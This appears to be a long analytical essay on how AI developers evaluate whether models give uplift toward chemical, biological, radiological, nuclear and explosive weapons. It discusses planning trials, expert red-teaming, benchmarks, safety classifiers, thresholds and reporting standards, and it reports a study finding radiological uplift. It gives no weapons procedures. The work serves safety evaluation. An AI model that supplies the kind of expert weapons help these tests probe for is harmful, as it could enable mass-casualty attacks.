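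Biology is probably the best available stand-in for chemistry. Both involve planning, manual work and the diagnosis of failed experiments, and DualChem suggests that models also help chemistry graduates answer questions. The finding that failures caused by bad plans can be mistaken for poor manual skill should also apply to chemistry. The size of the effect at the bench may differ, because living cells and chemical processes go wrong in different ways and because chemistry graduates start with laboratory experience that the beginners in the biology trials lacked.

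For nuclear weapons, a trial that provides all the materials removes what is probably the main obstacle for a non-state group. The Yemen case is closer to a state programme, which has engineers, equipment and an organisation, and may want to save time on software. However, the case provides no evidence about producing nuclear material.

The biology trials are a particularly poor guide to explosives because participants could try again safely, openly and as often as they liked. A model would have less opportunity to help people recover from mistakes when a failure can injure someone or attract the police. Good advice before the first attempt would matter more, and the eight-week trial mainly shows how unreliable mid-2025 models were at giving it.

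## A trial that compared the domains directly

Most trials of AI assistance have covered one domain at a time, usually biology, so comparisons between domains have relied heavily on guesswork. Amazon and Nemesys Insights, an outside firm that assesses Amazon's models for CBRN risks, reduced that guesswork by covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios in one study. Non-experts wrote attack plans that nobody would carry out, some with help from an AI model that Amazon had not yet released and others with only the internet. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Gupta and colleagues, who published the results in July 2026, confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, which harm people through radiation or contamination without a nuclear explosion.

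The study applies a threshold from Amazon's safety framework. A model crosses it by giving "expert-level, interactive instruction" that provides material uplift beyond other public research or tools and would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon. Testing for this requires defining what counts as a non-expert, as material and as reliable, so Gupta and colleagues set a separate criterion for each term in advance.

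### Who took part

The organisers invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered. After checking their backgrounds, the organisers had 527 usable "red teams" (people who play the attacker in a test). Gupta and colleagues also call them 527 participants, so most teams were probably one person. The group sizes they list add up to 531, a difference too small to affect the results.

The four groups of "non-experts" started with different levels of training. Participants in the chemical, biological and radiological parts had passed at least one relevant college-level course but had not finished a degree in the field. The nuclear part had no minimum requirement and allowed at most two courses in nuclear science.

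Gupta and colleagues left out people with more training because they thought such people could plan an attack without a model. DualChem gives some reason to doubt this for chemistry, since graduates scored higher with a model. The trial by Gupta and colleagues provides no evidence about uplift to such graduates.

### Help from scratch and help in revising

The organisers divided each domain's participants into three groups of 35 to 49, with a similar mix of experience with language models in each group.

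| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Wrote a plan with the internet only | Revised it with the model |
| Control only | Wrote a plan with the internet only | Did not take part |
| Treatment only | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not take part |

This design measures two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the benefit of having the model while writing a plan from scratch. Gupta and colleagues estimated it by comparing the treatment group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two groups. Revisionist uplift is the benefit of using the model to improve an existing plan. They estimated it by comparing each crossover participant's second version with the first.

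A model could be good at writing a first draft of a plan and bad at improving one. Writing a plausible first draft mostly takes information, but improving a draft requires finding its flaws, which is closer to the diagnostic skill that Jia and colleagues think takes people years to learn. In at least one domain, Gupta and colleagues found that the model made plans better in one comparison and worse in the other, and both changes were statistically significant.

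The comparison of revised plans has a weakness, because nobody revised a plan without the model. The crossover group had four more hours and already knew the task, so its plans might have improved without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists practice among the things people can mistake for an effect of AI. A fourth group that revised its plans with only the internet would have shown how much of the gain came from extra time.

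### The decision rule

Technical experts scored the science in each plan for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. Operational experts, with backgrounds in fields such as policing, intelligence or the study of terrorism, scored the non-scientific parts. At least two experts of each kind graded every plan, and another joined them when their scores differed widely.

A domain counted as showing material uplift if at least one type of score met two conditions:

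- The gain was statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for the number of tests.
- The gain was at least 10% of the length of the scale.

The same score had to meet both conditions in both the generative and the revisionist comparison.

The correction is necessary because the study used many scores. If a model had no effect and researchers ran 20 independent tests at the 5% level, they would have a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Gupta and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each would need a p-value of 0.25% or less.

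Suppose, with invented scores on a 100-point scale, that plans written without the model average 40 and plans written from scratch with it average 52, a statistically significant gain of 12 points. People who revise their plans with the model improve from 40 to 44. This gain of 4 points is less than the required 10, so the score does not pass, even if the gain is significant. The score would have passed if the revised plans had averaged 51 and that gain had been significant.

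The rule makes false alarms unlikely. For example, extra practice might produce a gain in the revisionist comparison, but it could not produce one in the generative comparison. But the rule can miss real uplift. The invented model above helps people write plans, and an attacker who wanted a plan could start from scratch. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably worry about a large gain in either comparison.

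The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. In a typical domain, the generative comparison was between about 45 plans written with the model and about 90 written without it. By a rough calculation, a single test at the 5% level on that many plans would detect a real gain of half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) about three-quarters of the time. Correcting for 20 tests would lower that to less than 40% of the time, and the score would still have to pass the revisionist comparison. A failure to pass is therefore weak evidence that the model did not help.

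### Results by domain

The experts also judged whether the instruction in the plans written or revised with the model was as good as that of an experienced teacher with a PhD.

| Domain | Plans written or revised with the model | Share rated expert-level or better | Material uplift confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | No |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | Yes |
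| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | No |

All four domains easily passed the 10% mark that Gupta and colleagues had set for expert-level instruction. They conclude that such instruction is now a baseline capability and does not distinguish the domains. It is a poor measure of uplift, because experts gave the top ratings almost equally often in the chemical and radiological domains, but only one of the two showed material uplift. Good instruction adds little if people can find something as good on the internet or fail to use it well.

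Gupta and colleagues found no technical uplift in the chemical domain, but the operational side of the plans improved when people revised them with the model, and this gain came close to the threshold. For the radiological domain, they describe significant generative uplift in the technical scores in their written account, but say less about the revisionist gain that the rule also required.

The results for a further criterion, reliability, need more caution. Gupta and colleagues compared the experts' estimates of success with the rates at which past plots in the same domain had succeeded. The radiological estimates exceeded both of the thresholds based on those rates, the chemical estimates exceeded one of two, and the biological and nuclear estimates exceeded none. But the thresholds differed greatly between domains. The radiological thresholds were the lowest, and they came from only 42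 recorded plots, compared with 387 for chemical weapons. Meeting this criterion may therefore be due as much to a low threshold as to the model's capability.

### How far the domains really differ

Gupta and colleagues sensibly advise evaluating each domain separately. However, their results are weaker evidence of a difference between domains than they appear in the table, because a significant result in one domain and a non-significant result in another do not show that the two differ.

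Suppose a model raises scores by 12 points in one domain, with a 95% range from 2 to 22, and by 8 points in another, with a range from −2 to 18. Only the first gain is statistically significant. The difference between them is 4 points, with a range from about −10 to 18, so the model could easily have helped more in the second domain. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends testing such differences directly and notes that this takes about four times as many participants as testing for an effect.

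The radiological domain had the fewest plans and only 35 people who started with the model, so having more data does not explain its result. But small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size, so the true gain may be smaller than the measured one. Better writing alone is also unlikely to explain the result, because although fluent AI text can impress graders, it should have done so in every domain.

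Each domain had its own technical panel, so differences between graders could explain some of the contrast between chemical and radiological weapons. They are less likely to explain the contrast between radiological and nuclear weapons, because largely the same people sat on both panels. But the radiological and nuclear participants had different tasks and backgrounds.

Gupta and colleagues also tested only one scenario in each of the four domains, and another chemical or biological scenario might have given a different result. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies, one of whom warned that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on others.

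Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, report the same pattern from a Nemesys study with nearly 800 participants. The model was below Amazon's overall CBRN threshold but gave meaningful uplift in the radiological domain. Gupta and colleagues likewise summarise their result as below the threshold overall but slightly above it for radiological weapons. A single CBRN verdict can therefore hide differences between domains. Gupta and colleagues do not name their model, and the two reports probably describe the same study or closely related ones, so the Nova report is not independent confirmation.

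### Mitigation and retesting

Under its framework, Amazon will not deploy a model that reaches a threshold until it has added safeguards, and it will then evaluate the model again. After the radiological result, the developers updated the model's content filter and added training data aimed at the kinds of help the study had identified. Gupta and colleagues report that in follow-up testing the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

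The retest measures the help the model gives with its safeguards in place, so it does not show that the radiological barrier is higher than the first test suggested. Someone with a similarly able model without safeguards could still get the original help. A small retest is also easier to pass, because a model passes when researchers find no significant gain, and small studies often miss real gains.

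### What the study can show about tacit knowledge

The participants only wrote plans, so the study did not test somatic skill. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos distinguish knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift", in which a beginner becomes able to do the work competently. Gupta and colleagues measured only knowledge-based uplift. They acknowledge that their experts' estimates are projections and that letting participants carry out the plans would be unethical. The hands-on biology trials showed that a workable plan does not guarantee success in the laboratory.

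A written plan can contain relational knowledge, but the scores do not separate it from published facts. Participants had only a few hours, so the instructions also let graders give a brief bullet-point plan a high score for completeness if they were fairly sure that its author could have added the details. An expert grader might therefore credit a beginner with knowledge that only experienced people have.

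The graders' beliefs about tacit knowledge could also affect the results, because technical experts estimated how likely an attacker was to carry out the science successfully. Suppose one expert believed that a person with this background would succeed only 8% of the time, even with perfect instructions. A model that turned a useless plan into a perfect one could then raise that expert's estimate by at most 8 points, which is below the 10 that the rule requires. If experts in one field think tacit knowledge is a bigger barrier than experts in another do, the study could find less uplift in that field whether or not they are right. The accuracy and completeness scores avoid this problem because they depend only on the plan.

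The study gave only limited attention to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main concern, whether the stages of a project fit together. Graders scored each stage as if all earlier stages had succeeded, and considered the whole plan only in their final ratings. A gain at one stage was enough to meet the criterion for material uplift. This is a reasonable way to find where a model helps, but it does not show that the help would be enough to complete a project. The study also did not test collective knowledge, since a plan written in a day does not require a team that has learned to work together.

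The nuclear task was about moving nuclear material, and participants did not have to plan how to produce the material or build a weapon. The lack of confirmed uplift is therefore not evidence for or against MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim that weapon design depends on experienced judgement, or Kemp's claim that most states could now master enrichment. It is also weak evidence that material is the binding constraint, because the study did not vary whether participants had any.

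Another problem is that the comparison group used a traditional search engine, while Amazon's threshold refers to uplift beyond all other public tools, which now include many capable AI models. If a rival's public model would have helped just as much, the radiological uplift came from AI in general, and withholding this model would have made little difference. But the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) notes that search engines increasingly include AI, so people in a comparison group may get some AI help without asking for it, which would make the measured uplift too small. Paskov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to say exactly which tools their comparison group is meant to represent.

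The study did not include conventional explosives, because Amazon's threshold covers only CBRN weapons. It confirmed uplift only in the radiological domain, so it provides no positive finding for chemical or nuclear weapons. The study does not explain why the model helped in the radiological domain, and Gupta and colleagues give high priority to investigating this. A smaller need for tacit knowledge is only one possible explanation.

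## How evaluations should differ by domain

The three views of tacit knowledge call for different tests. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, developers should test whether people can fit the stages of a project together. Brent and McKelvey want better benchmarks of how much a model helps both beginners and skilled people. If the main obstacle is getting material, as it seems to be for a small group that wants a nuclear weapon, a developer would learn little about the group's chances from either test. Developers therefore need to judge what the main obstacle is in each domain, and for each kind of user, before they choose a test.

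They also need a test that a harmless model would probably fail. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model gives real practical help. Let a be the chance that a model which helps passes the test, and b the chance that a model which doesn't help passes anyway. By Bayes' theorem, if the model passes, the chance that it gives real help is

P(help | pass) = a ÷ (a + b)

As an illustration, a might be 0.95 and b might be 0.90 on an easy quiz. A pass then raises the developer's estimate only from 50% to 51%, but a failure lowers it to 33%. An easy quiz is therefore useful mainly for clearing weak models.

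Hands-on trials can have the opposite weakness, which is that they miss real uplift. The eight-week biology trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If such a trial has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and we start with a 50% probability that AI doubles the odds, a positive result raises that probability to 88%, while a null result lowers it only to 40%.

### What each kind of test can detect

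The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice test that developers use to measure hazardous knowledge. Krishna and colleagues gave Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite the test's 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions. The model answered 82% of the biology questions correctly, no better than the older Nova 1.0 Pro. But on ProtocolQA, in which a model has to correct an error in a laboratory procedure, it scored 49%, compared with 34% for the older model. Two models can therefore perform similarly on a test of recall but differ considerably in how well they correct laboratory procedures.

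The answer format of a test can also hide a newer model's progress. OpenAI's o3 and its older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory faults, when they had to pick one answer. On a harder version that required every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, according to Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*

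In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and then rate that help. Anthropic asked experts to score Claude Mythos 5.1's uplift from 0 to 4 for its September 2026 system card (the developer's public report on the model). Two chemistry experts thought the model's help was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's. A third gave it 0, the score for nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, so an average would not match any of the three experts' ratings.

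Specialists can spot unwritten details that a quiz would leave out, but they also bring their own tacit knowledge when they test a model. Anthropic's testers found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. Some of the model's numbers were guesses, and some were wrong by a factor of ten or more. A good rating from an expert may therefore overstate what a beginner would get from the same model.

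In planning trials, the people whose uplift is in question use the model themselves. Anthropic ran a harmless one in which five biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in language models to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Specialists still noticed a trade-off that the model had not mentioned.

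The exercise had only five teams, and all of them used a model, so it can't show how much of the generalists' success came from AI. Unlike a quiz, though, it does address whether a model can stand in for a specialist's judgement.

| Instrument | Relational knowledge | Somatic skill | Collective knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Only what fits in a written answer | None | None |
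| Expert red-teaming | Yes, if the expert notices what is missing | Expert's estimate only | Expert's estimate only |
| Planning trial | Yes, but mixed with published facts | Graders' estimate only | Little, unless established teams take part |
| Hands-on proxy task | Yes, but mixed with published facts | Yes | Little, unless established teams take part |

None of these instruments measures collective knowledge well, because a team needs months or years to build it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's proposal to watch working scientists use AI in real experiments probably comes closest. The instruments also don't measure access to material, which a developer has to judge from other evidence.

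### Which domains the companies cover

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since July 2026, has thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons. It names weapons development as a field where fully automated research could be dangerous, but for now the company tests only for the automation of AI research. OpenAI's 2025 framework and Amazon's framework divide the domains differently.

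| Document | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Conventional explosives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (July 2026) | Thresholds shared with biology | Thresholds shared with chemistry | No threshold | No threshold |
| Anthropic's tests under that policy for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Human-run tests | Human-run and automated tests | None | None |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | Threshold shared with biology | Threshold shared with chemistry | Category for more research | No category |
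| Amazon's framework | Threshold shared across CBRN | Threshold shared across CBRN | Threshold shared across CBRN | Not included |
| Amazon's tests of Nova 2.0 Lite (January 2026) | Automated tests and planning trial | Automated tests and planning trial | Planning trial only | None |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro report, published in June 2025, included both the chemistry and biology questions from WMDP. Judging by the tests that Reed and colleagues reviewed, reports on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 from the same spring listed only biological benchmarks. These companies have since released much newer models, so this describes past practice.

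Amazon's planning trial found uplift only in the radiological domain, for which the company had no automated test. A developer that ran trials only when automated tests raised concern would have had no warning about that domain.

After releasing Claude Opus 4 with safeguards for all CBRN weapons, Anthropic explained that it had made biological weapons a major initial focus because of its assessment of their possible consequences. This is a sensible reason to test biology first, but it concerns the size of the harm, so it is no evidence that tacit knowledge protects the other domains better.

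In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold to its policy for substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes developing CBRN weapons (Anthropic, 2026). The policy's two weapons thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons, and concern people with basic technical training and well-resourced teams. The history of nuclear programmes suggests that AI would help states most, so the 2025 wording was better suited to nuclear weapons.

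A company may still work on a domain for which it has no threshold. Anthropic tests its models for nuclear risks with the US government and has a separate framework for its legal obligations. The Jerusalem Post reported that it has also advertised for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, although hiring an expert is not the same as publishing a test.

### The argument that chemical and explosive threats get too little attention

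Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue in their TIME article *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that developers have built their safety systems around one scenario, a lone terrorist who starts a pandemic. Companies promised at the Seoul AI summit to reduce risks across the CBRNe domains, yet some publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic and give no details about chemical weapons or improvised explosives. Hersman and Nelson also think that state programmes and terrorist groups get too little attention.

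They argue that tests about viruses cannot replace tests about other weapons, because each kind of weapon involves different technical steps. This is consistent with the biology trials, whose results apply only partly to chemistry and hardly at all to nuclear or explosives work.

The complaint about missing tests is only partly right for chemistry. A month before the article appeared, Amazon reported a chemistry quiz, a chemical planning trial and a test of whether the model could recognise 105 chemicals from images and respond safely to questions about them. Anthropic published its chemistry experts' ratings later in the year, and the contents list of another Anthropic system card includes a section on chemical risk evaluations. But every automated weapons test in the Mythos 5.1 card concerned biology. The complaint is more accurate for explosives, which none of the company documents in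 the table covers. Expert meetings can have a similar bias. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* reports that more than 100 specialists met in California in April 2026 to discuss nuclear and biological weapons.

Hersman and Nelson add that someone who explores a chemical or explosive attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. Aum Shinrikyo pursued both chemical and biological weapons, but the article gives no evidence of how common this is. Explosive attacks are frequent enough to justify evaluations for explosives even if few attackers move on to biological weapons.

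### Nuclear tests need a government partner

Some nuclear information is classified, so a company testing a model's nuclear knowledge can't always tell whether the model has guessed a secret or made a mistake. Its staff also can't write realistic questions without risking disclosure. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* gives the sensitivity of nuclear information as the reason for working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile.

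Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) were already testing whether Claude would share sensitive nuclear information when Axios published *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* in November 2024. A month earlier, President Biden had called on the Energy Department, which includes the NNSA, and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

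Anthropic, the NNSA and the department's laboratories then built a classifier, an AI system that sorts nuclear-related conversations into harmless and concerning ones. The agency supplied a list of risk indicators. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that Anthropic's partners checked the classifier's judgements on more than 300 invented prompts, which protected users' privacy. In preliminary tests, the classifier was right 96% of the time. Anthropic now runs it on real conversations with Claude and says early results are good.

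That figure measures how well the classifier recognises a concerning conversation, not how much Claude could help a weapons programme. It also combines missed concerning conversations with false alarms, and FedScoop points out that the system may flag innocent people. When real threats are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct flags. In a hypothetical case where one nuclear conversation in 10,000 is concerning and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, reviewers would have to read about 100 harmless conversations for every concerning one.

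Outsiders can't check a classified test, and the government that runs it may also be the developer's customer. Axios noted that developers were competing for government contracts, and that Anthropic had just formed a partnership with the defence contractor Palantir and Amazon's cloud business. This is a reason to have a second body, such as a safety institute with security-cleared staff, confirm what the test covered and how well it supports the conclusion, though it doesn't show that the NNSA was lenient with any developer.

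Because small groups mostly lack material, the government partners should focus on states and ask how much time a model or a team of agents would save people who are already trained. They could do this with cleared specialists and keep the details secret. They would still have to pair the result with a separate assessment of access to material.

### Chemical tests should include trained people

Chemistry is better suited to hands-on trials, because researchers can use harmless laboratory work that requires similar general skills. The choice of participants matters as much as the task, because trained people can act on advice that beginners can't. DualChem tested chemistry graduates, but only on written questions, and Amazon's planning trial excluded graduates.

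Including trained people also makes a trial more likely to detect an effect. If p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it, a trial that should have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

people in each group. Suppose that AI raises beginners' success from 5% to 7.5% and trained people's from 40% to 60%. These invented gains have the same ratio, 1.5, but the trial would need about 1,470 beginners in each group and only about 95 trained people.

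A trial of trained people alone would not settle whether AI can make up for a lack of training. A good design would recruit people at several levels of training, measure their skills directly and report each level separately. It could then test whether Anthropic's observation from red-teaming, that experienced users catch the model's mistakes while beginners carry them forward, holds in other settings. If it does, uplift should rise with training, at least until people no longer need the help.

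Scale-up is harder to evaluate because a short bench task tests little of the know-how it requires. Harmless work with industrial chemists would test more of this know-how but cost more. Without such work, a null result at the bench would apply only to bench work.

### Explosives tests should count old public information

The hardest part of an explosives test is choosing the baseline. A model that repeats instructions that have long been public adds no information, but one that also identifies the accurate parts would save a reader time and prevent mistakes.

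Evaluators could use two baselines to distinguish new knowledge from better sorting of public information. Specialists would first judge whether a model's answer goes beyond anything that has been public for years, then compare it with what an ordinary person finds by searching. An answer that exceeds only the second baseline sorts existing information better without adding to it. It may still be dangerous, but withholding the model would do less good if other public models sort the material equally well.

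Realistic hands-on trials would be unsafe, so these tests can't measure the practical experience that Kenney thinks militants need. Police records can fill some of the gap if investigators note what a suspect asked a model, what the suspect already knew and why the plot failed or succeeded. Because companies hold the conversations while governments hold the case files, Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which staff with security clearance could examine both. The combined records would also allow comparisons between plots with and without AI.

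Any threshold for explosives should reflect how often people attempt attacks as well as the harm from each one.

### Reporting results so that outsiders can check them

Better tests are of limited use if readers can't tell what the tests involved. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, written after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test is relevant to, how evaluators built and scored it, how they got the model to perform at its best, the results, the comparison with humans and the conclusions.

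Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the three reports from spring 2025. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion in part or in full, so companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. No report met any of the other seven. No company published a sample question, fully described how it prompted the model, or said what result would have proved its conclusion wrong.

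Leaving out a comparison can change how a result looks. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with those of older Gemini models, and the comparison showed modest progress. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

The standard judges how well a company reports a test, not whether the test measures the right obstacle. A company could describe a biology quiz perfectly and still learn nothing about chemical skill. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which gives advice from Canada's AI safety institute, helps address this by asking evaluators to state a test's purpose and the uses it should inform. For weapons tests, that would mean naming the domain, the kind of user and the obstacle.

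The criteria in the first version of the standard also don't cover human uplift trials or red-teaming. Amazon's radiological finding and Anthropic's chemical ratings came from those methods, so the evidence most relevant to differences between domains has the least settled reporting rules. The standard's developers say it would be relatively simple to extend it to other domains. Nuclear tests may be an exception, because even a sample question could be secret.

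### Cost, publication and speed

Hands-on trials are too expensive to run in every domain for every model. Developers can use cheap tests to clear weak models and save the trials for the rest. Anthropic already says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. But screening with cheap tests only works in domains that have them. Governments or industry groups could also pay for one trial that covers several companies' models. Such a trial would be more useful in chemistry than in a domain where most groups cannot get the material anyway.

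Publishing a detailed account of where a model helps could guide an attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that companies leave out sensitive details, show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* proposes three tiers of disclosure for biological test results. The main findings, limitations and an outline of the methods would be public. Full threat models and detailed analysis would go to trusted networks, and specific weaknesses in a model would stay private.

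The Forum allows the tier to depend on the result. That is sensible for a single test, but if reassuring results are published and alarming ones stay private, the public record will make models look safer than they are. A company could avoid this by announcing each test before running it and having an outside body confirm how many results it withheld. Independent evaluators can also help by publishing their own reports, as SecureBio did for a model it tested before release.

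Speed is the most serious objection. The Active Site trial took more than a year to organise and run, while Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 about two months after Mythos 5.1 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Even automated tests go out of date quickly. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the newest automated test in the Mythos 5.1 card of whether a model could replace scarce experts dated from May.

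A developer can add safeguards without waiting for proof that they are needed. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that Mythos 5.1 can significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, but it applies the protections meant for a model that can. Trials are still worth running because some of their findings, such as how often trained chemists complete a task without AI or at which stage beginners go wrong, will not change with every model release. Researchers can use those findings to decide which quick tests to trust, then repeat those tests on each new model.

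For this to work, companies must say in advance what score would make them act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not cross Anthropic's higher weapons threshold, but asks what number would have. In that model's planning exercises, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Yet graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the reports without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Mowshowitz doubts that the method will give warning before a model makes the decisive step, since each release looks like a modest improvement on the last. Setting a limit for each domain in advance would at least stop a company from judging every new model only against the one before it.
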